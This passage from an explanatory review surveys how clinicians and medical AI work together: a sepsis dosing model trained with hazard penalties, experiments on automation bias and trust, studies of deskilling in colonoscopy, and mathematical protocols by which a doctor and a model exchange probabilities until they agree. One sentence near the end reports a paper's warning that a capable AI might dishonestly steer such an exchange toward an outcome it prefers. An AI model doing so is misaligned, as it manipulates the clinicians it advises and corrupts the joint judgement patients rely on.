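| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and high pressure in the central veins | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

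In three of the four situations, the original AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians had made. In the fourth, withholding fluid from patients who were probably short of it, the difference could have been due to chance.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they reached by trial and error. Clinicians had made one of the four hazardous decisions 21,489 times. The original model would have made 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. The retraining appeared to reduce performance only slightly. The model's estimated total reward, calculated from the old records, fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Part of that fall was inevitable because the new reward included penalties. Such estimates are also unreliable because they are based on the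 outcomes of patients the model did not treat.

Penalizing hazardous decisions during training makes the model less likely to recommend them, but it does not block a dose at the bedside as a fixed limit would. The retrained model still recommended a hazardous decision in 1.9% of the data points, compared with 2.2% for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues also list hazards they had not yet included, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with congestive heart failure. If the AI Clinician were used in this form, the doctor would have to catch all of these hazardous recommendations.

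The table gives some reason to doubt that she would. In more than half of the data points with low blood pressure, clinicians gave no vasopressor and almost no fluid. A doctor who would have done the same is unlikely to object when the AI recommends it. But some of these decisions were probably sensible. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and the records probably include some patients receiving end-of-life care. The analysis used only records, and Festor and colleagues say bedside clinicians need to assess the system before hospitals adopt it widely.

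### Can clinicians tell wrong advice from right?

The best-known evidence that clinicians often cannot catch an AI's errors is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

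The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones gave the wrong grade for more than half of those images.

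The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working AI, and the radiologists saw them from the start. Some radiologists might have resisted the wrong suggestions if they had been asked for their own grade first. A hospital would also be unlikely to buy an AI that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment shows that expert readers can follow wrong advice often, at least when they see it with the image and after a run of correct suggestions.

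A more recent study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly how well clinicians spot errors. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation presented as an AI's, and prescribed again. The doctors then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the patient the recommended doses automatically. The researchers had written all the recommendations, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor.

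The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. Festor and colleagues also report a figure of 92%, which counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion, because they assumed a senior colleague would probably have rejected the advice. The doctors did far better than the radiologists. But the unsafe recommendations were extreme, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, so they were much easier to notice than a mammogram graded one step too low. The doctors had also written down their own doses first, were under no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on live patients.

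The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If an AI gave unsafe advice for 50 of every 1,000 patients, doctors who stopped recommendations at the same rates would stop about 42 unsafe ones and 276 safe ones. About seven of every eight recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping a safe recommendation may do little harm when the doctor's own treatment is good, but the patient often loses whatever advantage the AI offered.

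This is a particular problem for an AI that is better than its users. Its most valuable advice would be advice that clinicians would not have thought of, and some of it would look wrong to them. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". Clinicians have to separate new advice that is better from new advice that is harmful, and in sepsis they have no agreed answer to compare it with. The 38 doctors prescribed widely different doses from identical information, so a doctor often disagreed with the AI no more than with a colleague.

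Training might help clinicians catch AI errors. *Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier experiment on how physicians respond to advice, suggests that before clinicians use an AI, they should see a library of test cases chosen to reveal its strengths and weaknesses, but it leaves open what such training should look like in practice. For now, the evidence supports relying on experienced doctors to catch gross errors when they have time to look, but there is much less reason to rely on them to catch subtle ones.

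### Time, information and authority

A doctor who can recognise a bad recommendation still has to stop and look at it. The simulation allowed about seven minutes per patient, with no other patients waiting. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025), a review of research on physicians' attitudes, found 13 studies that reported workflow problems, including too many clicks and pop-ups, poor links with the patient's record, and screens that would not advance until the user dealt with an alert. A physician may dismiss such an alert just to reach the next page, and the log will record the dismissal as a human decision.

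Clinicians often have information that the AI lacks, which is a good reason to keep a human in the decision. The feverish patient's physician knew that he had had heart failure for years, but the software didn't have that information. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, found something similar when they showed a prototype to 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype displayed a patient's risk that treatment would fail to control the virus. Participants interpreted the risk using familiar laboratory measures, but said that patients' social circumstances were central to their own assessments.

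Clinicians who have the information to check an AI's advice may not go back to it. In the simulation, eye-tracking worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. They looked more at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one (an average of 960 fixations compared with 700), but they did not look more at the explanations on it. Nor did they look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They had already examined all three before they saw the advice, so they may have remembered what they needed, but they showed no sign of searching the evidence for the reason the AI had gone wrong.

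Clinicians nearly always have the formal authority to reject an AI's advice. In 18 of the studies that *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* covers, 64–86% of physicians and trainees agreed that a physician who disagreed with an AI would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. These respondents were predicting behaviour, and the mammography results suggest that physicians overestimate how often they would disagree with an AI.

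*Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), another review, reports that it is unclear how much weight physicians should give an algorithm's suggestion when they disagree with it. Two physicians who disagree can explain their reasoning and may find each other's mistakes, but some of the papers in the review argue that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning. Most of the reviewed authors nevertheless expect physicians to remain responsible for the result. A junior doctor could therefore be blamed for following the AI, and perhaps also for ignoring it.

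Colleagues can add to the pressure or relieve it. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the simulated nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Doctors kept to their decision in 95% of cases, but two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation were persuaded to accept it. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only when they can reach a senior. That seems right, and it means that a tool's safety depends partly on which staff are on duty.

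Time is shortest for the sickest patients, and clinicians seem to be more wary of AI in these cases. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments at one US health system. 75% said they would trust an AI's recommendation for stable ward patients, compared with 47% for patients who were getting worse and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Greater caution makes sense when a mistake could kill a patient within an hour. But the survey asked about AI in general, and an AI could be more reliable for critically ill patients than for stable ones, perhaps because critically ill patients have more monitoring data.

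Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts. Ten preferred an alert that let them opt in to the recommendation. This design protects their authority and reduces interruptions, but a busy clinician may ignore advice that would have corrected her.

### Does seeing outcomes correct trust?

Clinicians say their trust depends on evidence. In a survey of 57 clinicians by Darla and colleagues, 79% agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Of the 57, 22 had used AI in their clinical work, so most were judging something they had little experience of. Teach and Shortliffe similarly found in 1981 that physicians rated the ability to explain decisions above never making an error.

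Wu and colleagues found that trust among HIV clinicians was conditional and developed over time, although they showed participants a static mock-up with no model running. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as the psychologists tried a model that predicts which treatment a patient needs (*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*). The psychologists first tried to make sense of the model, then considered what could go wrong, and then decided when they would rely on it. They would accept it for low-risk work such as screening before an interview and wanted continuing data on its performance.

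The people in these interviews expect to adjust their trust as results come in. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians do this. For two experiments, they recruited people online who said they were doctors, with final samples of 105 and 118. Participants imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered, which is far better feedback than most hospitals provide.

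The labels were worthless. In Experiment 1, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. On a scale from 0 to 100, the correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 for both groups. In Experiment 2, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians' average results were as follows:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
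|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments the physicians treated more of the patients whom the AI had labelled as sensitive, and at the end they believed the drug worked better for those patients. In Experiment 1 they also rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Vinas and colleagues took no rating at the start, so trust may have fallen during the experiment, but it was still above the midpoint after 60 patients. Neither this rating nor the physicians' general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

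Part of the explanation may be that physicians changed the evidence they saw by following the labels. In Experiment 1, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would think the AI was right, although the only difference between the groups was how often she had treated them. She had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other to discover the error.

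That does not explain Experiment 2, where about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. She had to notice that untreated patients did just as well as treated ones. Vinas and colleagues link the high ratings to an illusion of causality, the tendency to credit a treatment when people often receive it and often recover.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to the AI, since they knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI worked. There were also only 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other. Two groups of that size with the same underlying recovery rate could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance, so the results could not firmly rule out a modest difference in sensitivity. These points excuse the physicians less in Experiment 2, where they gave a useless drug middling to high ratings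 even though the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them recover.

The experiments also had no group without labels and no group given labels from a human. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in lay people, using labels that were not described as coming from an AI. The problem may therefore lie with labels in general. It would still matter to hospitals, since many AI systems produce labels.

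Real physicians know their diseases and may be better at noticing when an AI's advice does not fit. But they see fewer outcomes, and they see them later and mixed in with everything else that happened to the patient. It seems unwise to expect individual clinicians to discover an AI's error rate from their own cases. A hospital could pool results across clinicians and report how often the AI was right for each kind of patient, which is close to what the Danish psychologists asked for.

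### Does the skill of checking last?

An AI that helps a doctor find disease may leave her with less practice at finding it alone. This matters for safety because AI also misses disease. Software for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, draws boxes around possible polyps. When it misses a polyp, the patient depends on the endoscopist to find it without its help.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the first direct evidence of lost skill, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145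 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A drop that size would matter to patients, but exposure to AI may not have caused it. Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI. Differences between the patients in the two periods, the season or some other change at the centres may have affected the results. The association remained after adjustment for other measured factors, which supports a causal link, but factors that nobody recorded could still explain it. Three months is too short to show whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear.

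Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Their measure was the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
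|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. Three of the six experienced endoscopists got worse and three got better, which is about what one would expect if little had changed.

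The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in some examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it. The Norwegian result is therefore not a straightforward failure to replicate the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. If so, the Norwegian result offers limited reassurance, because hospitals that buy these systems intend to keep using them. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

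The Norwegian trial was too small to exclude a modest decline. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland the figure was 0.69, below that range, though the two studies counted different things. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Inexperienced doctors also improve with practice, and their first and last phases were almost a year and a half apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

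Two other studies are evidence against lasting harm. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI held steady over the three years after AI was introduced, and that endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved further. Their study also cannot easily separate the effect of AI from that of time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. The sample is very small, but the result raises the possibility that AI can teach beginners where to look.

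The colonoscopy studies give reason to worry about loss of skill, though only one found evidence of it, in experienced doctors who were still using AI in other examinations. Endoscopy units could monitor for it by performing some colonoscopies without AI and tracking what each doctor finds.

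## Reaching agreement by exchanging predictions

When a clinician can only accept or overrule an AI's advice, one of the two judgements is lost, along with any evidence behind it. Instead, she and the AI could each estimate how likely a disease is, revise their estimates in light of the other's, and continue until they agree. Mathematicians and economists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s, and computer scientists have recently designed one for a doctor and a predictive model. It is much easier to guarantee that the two will agree than that their answer will be correct.

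### Answers, reasons and what the other party knows

Convergence can mean that the two parties' answers move closer together, that their reasons do, or that each forms an accurate picture of the other's information. Suppose the physician with the feverish patient changes her diagnosis from heart failure to pneumonia, which was the X-ray software's answer. Their answers have converged, but their reasons have converged only if both answers rest on the same evidence, such as the same shadow, weighed in roughly the same way. If she changed her mind because of a crackle she heard with her stethoscope, she and the software have the same answer for different reasons. They could also weigh the shadow identically and still give different answers, because she requires a higher probability before diagnosing pneumonia.

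To decide how much weight to give the other's answer, each party needs an estimate of what information the other has. The physician knows that the software had only the image, so she can combine its score with the patient's history. The software has no estimate of what she knows, since it computes the same score whoever is reading the X-ray.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners cannot "agree to disagree". *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) describes them as honest Bayesians, who start with a prior probability and update it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. If two such reasoners share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even though the two have seen different evidence.

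Common knowledge requires more than each party knowing the other's estimate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains it with Alice and Bob, who each estimate the chance of rain. For Alice's estimate to be common knowledge, Bob must know it, Alice must know that he knows it, he must know that she knows this, and so on without end. The same must hold for Bob's estimate. Under the theorem, estimates that are common knowledge must converge, but the reasons behind them can differ, because the result holds even if neither person has any idea what sort of evidence the other has.

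The parties can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities, each revising after hearing the other. Aaronson proved that on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough to bring their probabilities within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not depend on how much the parties know, so it is the same for two students as for a specialist and a model trained on a million scans.

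If a physician and her colleague are ideal Bayesians with the same prior, and she tells him that the chance of pneumonia is 90%, she should expect his next figure to be 90% on average, even if he had just said 5%. His evidence may push it above or below hers, but she has no reason to expect one more than the other. In real conversations, most people would expect a colleague to move only a little way towards their own figure.

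Aaronson lists reasons the theorem may not apply to people, such as that they discard unwelcome evidence or don't report their opinions candidly. Economists have mostly criticised the assumption of a shared prior. This assumption can fail with medical AI if, for example, developers train a model at a hospital where half the patients with a cough have pneumonia and then sell it to a clinic where a tenth do.

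### A worked example

Suppose half of the patients who get a certain scan have the disease, and a doctor and a model both start from this prior of 50%. The model detects something on the scan that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, so the finding has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives new odds of 4 to 1, so the model's prediction is 80%.

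The doctor has not seen the scan, but she has examined the patient and found a sign that is one third as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. Her odds are 1 to 3, so she says 25%.

Suppose also that the two findings are independent, in the sense that neither makes the other more or less likely among patients with the disease, or among patients without it. Their likelihood ratios can then be multiplied:

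1 × 4 × 1/3 = 4/3

Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of 57%. Averaging 80% and 25% gives 52.5%, which is wrong, though not by much in this case.

Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have the disease. If the scan finding appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, then 400 patients with the disease and 100 without it have the finding. If the doctor's sign appears in 20% of patients with the disease and 60% of those without it, then 80 of the 400 and 60 of the 100 have both findings. Of these 140 patients, 80 (57%) have the disease.

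The doctor and the model can both arrive at 57% without describing their evidence to each other. The model sends 80%. Because the doctor knows the prior was 50%, she can work out that the scan had a likelihood ratio of 4. She can then combine this with her own evidence and reply with 57%. From that reply, a suitably designed model can calculate that her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and also return 57%. The exchange conveys the strength of each side's evidence, but it doesn't tell the model which sign the doctor found.

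A doctor who simply adopts the model's 80%, as automation bias would lead her to do, reaches agreement sooner, but the agreed estimate leaves out her own evidence. If she did this for all 140 patients, she would expect 112 of them to have the disease when only 80 do.

If the doctor has also seen the scan, and both figures of 80% come from the same finding, the right answer is still 80%. But if each party treats the other's figure as new evidence, they multiply 4 by 4, get odds of 16 to 1, and agree on 94%. That would be correct if they had two independent findings, each with a ratio of 4. The parties exchange the same numbers in both cases, so each needs to know what the other has looked at to tell whether 80% or 94% is right.

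### When agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between a doctor and a model is evidence that they are right to the extent that they would be less likely to agree if they were wrong. This is why it matters that they have separate evidence. A doctor who always repeats the model's answer will agree with it even when it is wrong, so her agreement should not make a patient more confident in the answer. Aaronson similarly notes that two agents who ignore their evidence and both say 50% agree before exchanging any messages. His theorem covers only whether the parties agree with each other, not whether they are right.

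Parties who use all their evidence correctly can still settle on a poor answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract example that has a simple medical version. Suppose a drug works only for patients under 50 who carry a certain gene variant and for older patients who do not. Half of the patients are under 50, and half of each age group carry the variant. The doctor knows only the patient's age, and the model has only the genetic result. Each predicts a 50% chance that the drug will work, so they agree at once and have no reason to revise. The age and the genetic result together would have shown for certain whether the drug would work.

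Agreement on what to do can be just as unreliable. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, whose motivating examples include a physician and a diagnostic model, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct cases where two parties immediately agree on which action seems best but choose badly. If exchanging 10 well-chosen bits would have been enough for the best decision, the action they agree on can be worth as little as 2⁻⁵ (about 0.03) on a scale with a maximum of 1.

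Bedaywi and colleagues also show that an early agreement may dissolve if the exchange continues. Waiting until the agreed action will never change can require more communication than having the two parties send each other everything they have observed. These are worst cases constructed for a proof, and nobody has shown how common they are in medicine. But they do show that agreement alone is not a sufficient test of whether the exchange worked.

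### The protocol for a doctor and a model

Aumann's reasoners need a correct shared prior and calculations that are impossible in practice for something as complicated as a patient. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace these requirements with a condition on the predictions themselves. Their motivating case is a model that has learned from many more patients than any doctor sees, but lacks some of what the doctor observes, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The exchange works as follows:

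1. The model gives a probability that the patient has the disease.
2. The doctor sees this figure and replies with her own.
3. The model and the doctor continue to take turns, revising their figures.
4. They stop when the latest two figures differ by less than ε.
5. Both receive the true outcome, and the next case begins.

The condition is called conversation calibration. Each party's predictions must be well calibrated not only overall but also separately for each figure the other party might have given just before. For a given round, take all the cases in which the other party's last figure was *u* and the reply was *v*. Let *y* be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Then, over those cases,

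Σ (*v* − *y*) = 0

Among patients for whom the doctor responds to a given model prediction with a probability *v*, a proportion *v* have the disease. For example, if the model predicts 80% for each of 100 patients and the doctor responds with 57% for each, about 57 of them should have the disease.

A doctor can be calibrated in the ordinary sense and still fail this test. Suppose she says 57% as often after the model predicts 80% as after it predicts 30%, and 70% of patients in the first group and 44% in the second turn out to have the disease. Her figure is right on average, but she has ignored information in the model's prediction. The condition is still much weaker than being an ideal Bayesian, because it involves only the latest two figures, not the whole conversation. The theorem also allows for small errors and groups the other party's figures into bands.

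### Why the exchange has to end

The proof follows the squared error, (prediction − outcome)², averaged over cases. Take the 100 patients for whom the model's figure was 80% and the doctor's reply was 57%. Since 57 have the disease, the average squared error is

- 0.57 × 0.2² + 0.43 × 0.8² = 0.298 for the model's 80%
- 0.57 × 0.43² + 0.43 × 0.57² = 0.245 for the doctor's 57%

The difference is 0.053, the square of the 0.23 gap between the figures. In general, when a reply of *v* to a figure of *u* meets the condition, the average squared error in that group falls by (*u* − *v*)². If the two figures differ by at least ε, the error therefore falls by at least ε².

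In any round where the clinician and the AI still disagree on a share δ of cases, the error averaged over all cases falls by at least ε²δ. This average error starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. With enough cases, the two must therefore agree on all but a share δ of them within that many rounds. This matches Aaronson's result without his assumptions.

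A doctor may find it easier to suggest a test or treatment than to state a probability. Collina and colleagues give a second version in which the parties exchange only the action each thinks best. It requires a utility function, which assigns a score from 0 to 1 to each combination of action and outcome. A hospital would have to decide, for example, how bad a missed pneumonia is compared with a needless course of antibiotics. The condition on each party is similar, but it groups cases by the latest two actions instead of the latest two figures.

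| | Exchanging probabilities | Exchanging actions |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a message | 57% | Order a CT scan |
| Agreement | The figures differ by less than ε | Each party rates the other's action within ε of its own best |
| Improves with each round of disagreement | Squared error | Utility |
| Limit on rounds with enough cases | 1/(ε²δ) | About 1/(εδ) |
| Limit if ε and δ are both 0.1 | 1,000 | About 100 |

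No doctor will exchange 1,000 messages about a patient, or even 100, but these are loose worst-case limits. An average squared error of 1 would mean starting out completely certain and being wrong every time. Always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.25, and from that starting point the same argument limits the exchange to 250 rounds. The worked example needed three messages. Only an experiment can show how many rounds real cases would take.

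Exchanging actions has the lower limit, but it can lose information. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse an abstract task in which Alice has two pieces of evidence and Bob has one. Alice recommends an action based on her stronger piece. Bob's evidence is too weak to reverse it, so he repeats her recommendation whatever he has seen. Alice therefore learns nothing about his evidence, which she needs to interpret her other piece, and they settle on her first recommendation. In a quarter of cases, all the evidence together would have favoured the opposite action. If they had exchanged accurate probabilities, Alice could have told from Bob's how far his evidence weakened the case for her recommendation.

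### What the accuracy guarantee covers

The exchange also improves accuracy under the theorem. If there are enough cases and at least a share δ of them reach round *k*, the average squared error at that round is about *k*ε²δ lower than that of either opening prediction. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.001 per round, though the actual reduction may be larger.

The comparison averages over all cases, so the agreed figure for a particular patient may be worse than either opening figure. More importantly, the procedure is AI-first. The doctor gives her opening figure in reply to the model, so the theorem does not compare the agreed figure with what she would have concluded alone.

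A doctor can meet this condition by copying the model. Suppose the model is calibrated and she repeats its figure every time. Of the patients for whom both gave 80%, about 80% have the disease, so she meets the condition. They agree in the second round on every case, but the exchange has added nothing. Under the guarantee, the pair's predictions are no worse on average than the model's first predictions, but it does not require the doctor to use her own evidence.

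Some clinical tasks also need a set of possible answers rather than a single agreed figure. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that turning agreed beliefs into a reliable set is not straightforward.

### Using evidence that neither party holds alone

*Collaborative Prediction* strengthens the condition to rule out copying. Within each group of cases that share the same latest two figures, each party must predict at least as well as any rule from a chosen class that uses that party's own evidence. The doctor who copies the model fails this condition because she could have used the sign she found to separate lower-risk patients from the others the model put at 80%.

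If both parties meet this stronger condition and exchange predictions for long enough, their final predictions are on average about as accurate as the best weighted sum of all the findings that either party holds, and neither has to show the other its findings. This is a useful standard because simple risk scores are also weighted sums, although a weighted sum is not always the best possible use of the evidence.

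For more complicated rules, the proof needs what the paper calls a weak-learning condition. Whenever predictions from the pooled evidence can be more accurate than giving every patient the same figure, at least one party must be able to improve slightly on that single figure using only its own evidence. The drug whose effect depends on both age and a gene variant doesn't meet this condition, since age and the gene result are each useless alone. The condition is also necessary for this kind of proof, because without it both parties can predict as well as their own evidence allows and still be less accurate than they would be with the pooled evidence.

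The paper proves that some information can only be pooled through interaction. Suppose, in a medical case, that the model has a patient's current level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and the doctor knows the patient's usual level. Some people always have a high level, so the sign of kidney injury is a rise above the usual one. The usual level alone does not predict injury, so a doctor who had to give a probability before seeing anything else would give the same one for every patient. No formula could then recover her knowledge from the two separate predictions. If she sees the model's prediction first, she can infer roughly the current level and compare it with the usual one.

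Recording the doctor's judgement before she sees the model's prediction protects it from the model's influence. But the record may leave out knowledge that becomes useful only once she has seen the prediction, so she would need a chance to revise her judgement afterwards.

Pooling may also be slow. For two ideal Bayesians and weighted sums, the upper bound on the gap from the best pooled prediction shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−1/6), where *K* is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds. *Collaborative Prediction* assumes that both parties are honest, and warns that a capable AI might steer the exchange towards an outcome it prefers. A doctor who exaggerates her prediction to win the argument would also violate this assumption.

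### Can clinicians meet the condition?

Conversation calibration is easier to ensure for the model than for the doctor, who is assumed to meet it. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that turns any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, however the doctor behaves. The algorithm uses the original model for the first prediction. Its later predictions rely on a record of how often patients had the disease after the doctor gave a similar figure in that round, rather than on the scan.

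The algorithm needs the true outcome after every case, which hospitals often cannot supply. The proof also requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1, before multiplying by a constant. It allows for cases arriving in the worst possible order, so ordinary patients would probably require far fewer. Even a rough check that sorts the doctor's and the model's figures into ten bands each would have 100 combinations, and 50 patients in each would mean 5,000 patients with known outcomes for a single round.

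The evidence on how doctors use AI advice is not very encouraging. In Vinas and colleagues' experiment, physicians learned every outcome immediately but still judged a drug to be more effective for patients with a worthless AI label. In the studies that Campagner and colleagues compared, radiologists reading knee scans were hardly better than chance at telling when to change their answer. None of these studies collected probabilities before and after an exchange, so they don't test conversation calibration directly. But conversation calibration requires a doctor to give the AI's output about the right weight on average, which these doctors seemed to find difficult.

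A predictable bias might be correctable. Shi and colleagues describe a distorted report with the formula

reported figure = ½ + *c*(*p* − ½) + λ(*q* − ½)

where *p* is the probability the speaker should give, *q* is the other party's last figure, *c* measures overconfidence or underconfidence, and λ measures the pull towards the other party. Suppose the doctor in the worked example should say 57% but feels a pull of λ = 0.5 towards the model's 80%, with *c* = 1. She says 72%. A model that took this at face value would treat her evidence against the disease as much weaker than it is, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.65 instead of 0.33.

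If her bias is stable, a program can learn from past cases how to interpret her 72% when it follows an 80%, and recover the 57%. This works only if *c* is above zero, meaning that her evidence still affects her answer. The copying doctor has *c* = 0 and λ = 1, so her answer does not reflect her evidence and no correction can recover it.

Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on AI agents that saw different parts of a maze and had to choose a move together. Language models that exchanged their stated probabilities often did no better than when they exchanged proposed moves. Correcting the probabilities with data from earlier cases consistently improved the decisions. This supports the theory's emphasis on calibration, but a maze has a known solution, and a tired doctor's bias may be less stable than a program's.

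None of these papers tests the exchange with clinicians, and such a test may not exist yet. *Collaborative Prediction* leaves experiments to future work and states that realistic ones with people will probably be difficult. Before trying a full exchange, a hospital could record the model's probability, the doctor's reply and the eventual diagnosis for patients who will have a definitive test anyway. These records would show how far the doctor's replies in the first round are from conversation calibration, before anyone builds a system that depends on it.

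## When the pair is more accurate than either alone

Complementarity means that a clinician and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Outperforming the AI is usually harder than outperforming the clinician. An AI can make clinicians much more accurate and still be more accurate alone than the pair.

### Two conditions

The clinician in the earlier 100-case example got 87 cases right with the AI's advice, compared with 75 on her own and 85 for the AI. Since she never changed an answer that the AI agreed with, the pair's score could differ from the AI's only where she overruled it. She did so ten times. In 6 of those cases she corrected an AI error, and in 4 she threw away a right answer:

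85 + 6 − 4 = 87

The pair is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if the clinician's overrides fix more errors than they introduce, which means more than half of them have to be right.

The comparison with the clinician alone depends on the 20 cases where she switched to the AI's answer. She gained 16 right answers by switching and gave up 4 that she already had:

75 + 16 − 4 = 87

The pair beats the clinician only if the errors the AI corrects for her outnumber the right answers it talks her out of.

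Campagner and colleagues call the first condition human correction and the second algorithmic correction. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, only human correction needs checking, because a pair that beats the AI must also beat her. If she is more accurate, only algorithmic correction needs checking. If the clinician sometimes changes an answer the AI agrees with, both sums must also include the number of those changes that were right minus the number that were wrong.

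The clinician and the AI can correct each other's errors only when they are wrong about different patients. In the example, the clinician alone was right in 10 cases, so she could correct at most 10 AI errors. If she had also been wrong in those cases, every override would have been a mistake.

A more accurate AI is harder for a clinician to improve on. Suppose an update raises the AI's score from 85 to 95, while the clinician would still get 75 right alone. There are now 23 cases that only the AI gets right and 3 that only she does. If she still resists the AI's wrong advice in 60% of those 3 cases, she corrects 1.8 errors on average. To improve on the AI's score, she now has to accept more than 92% of its right advice when they disagree, compared with more than 70% before the update.

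### Seven clinical studies and the dominance trap

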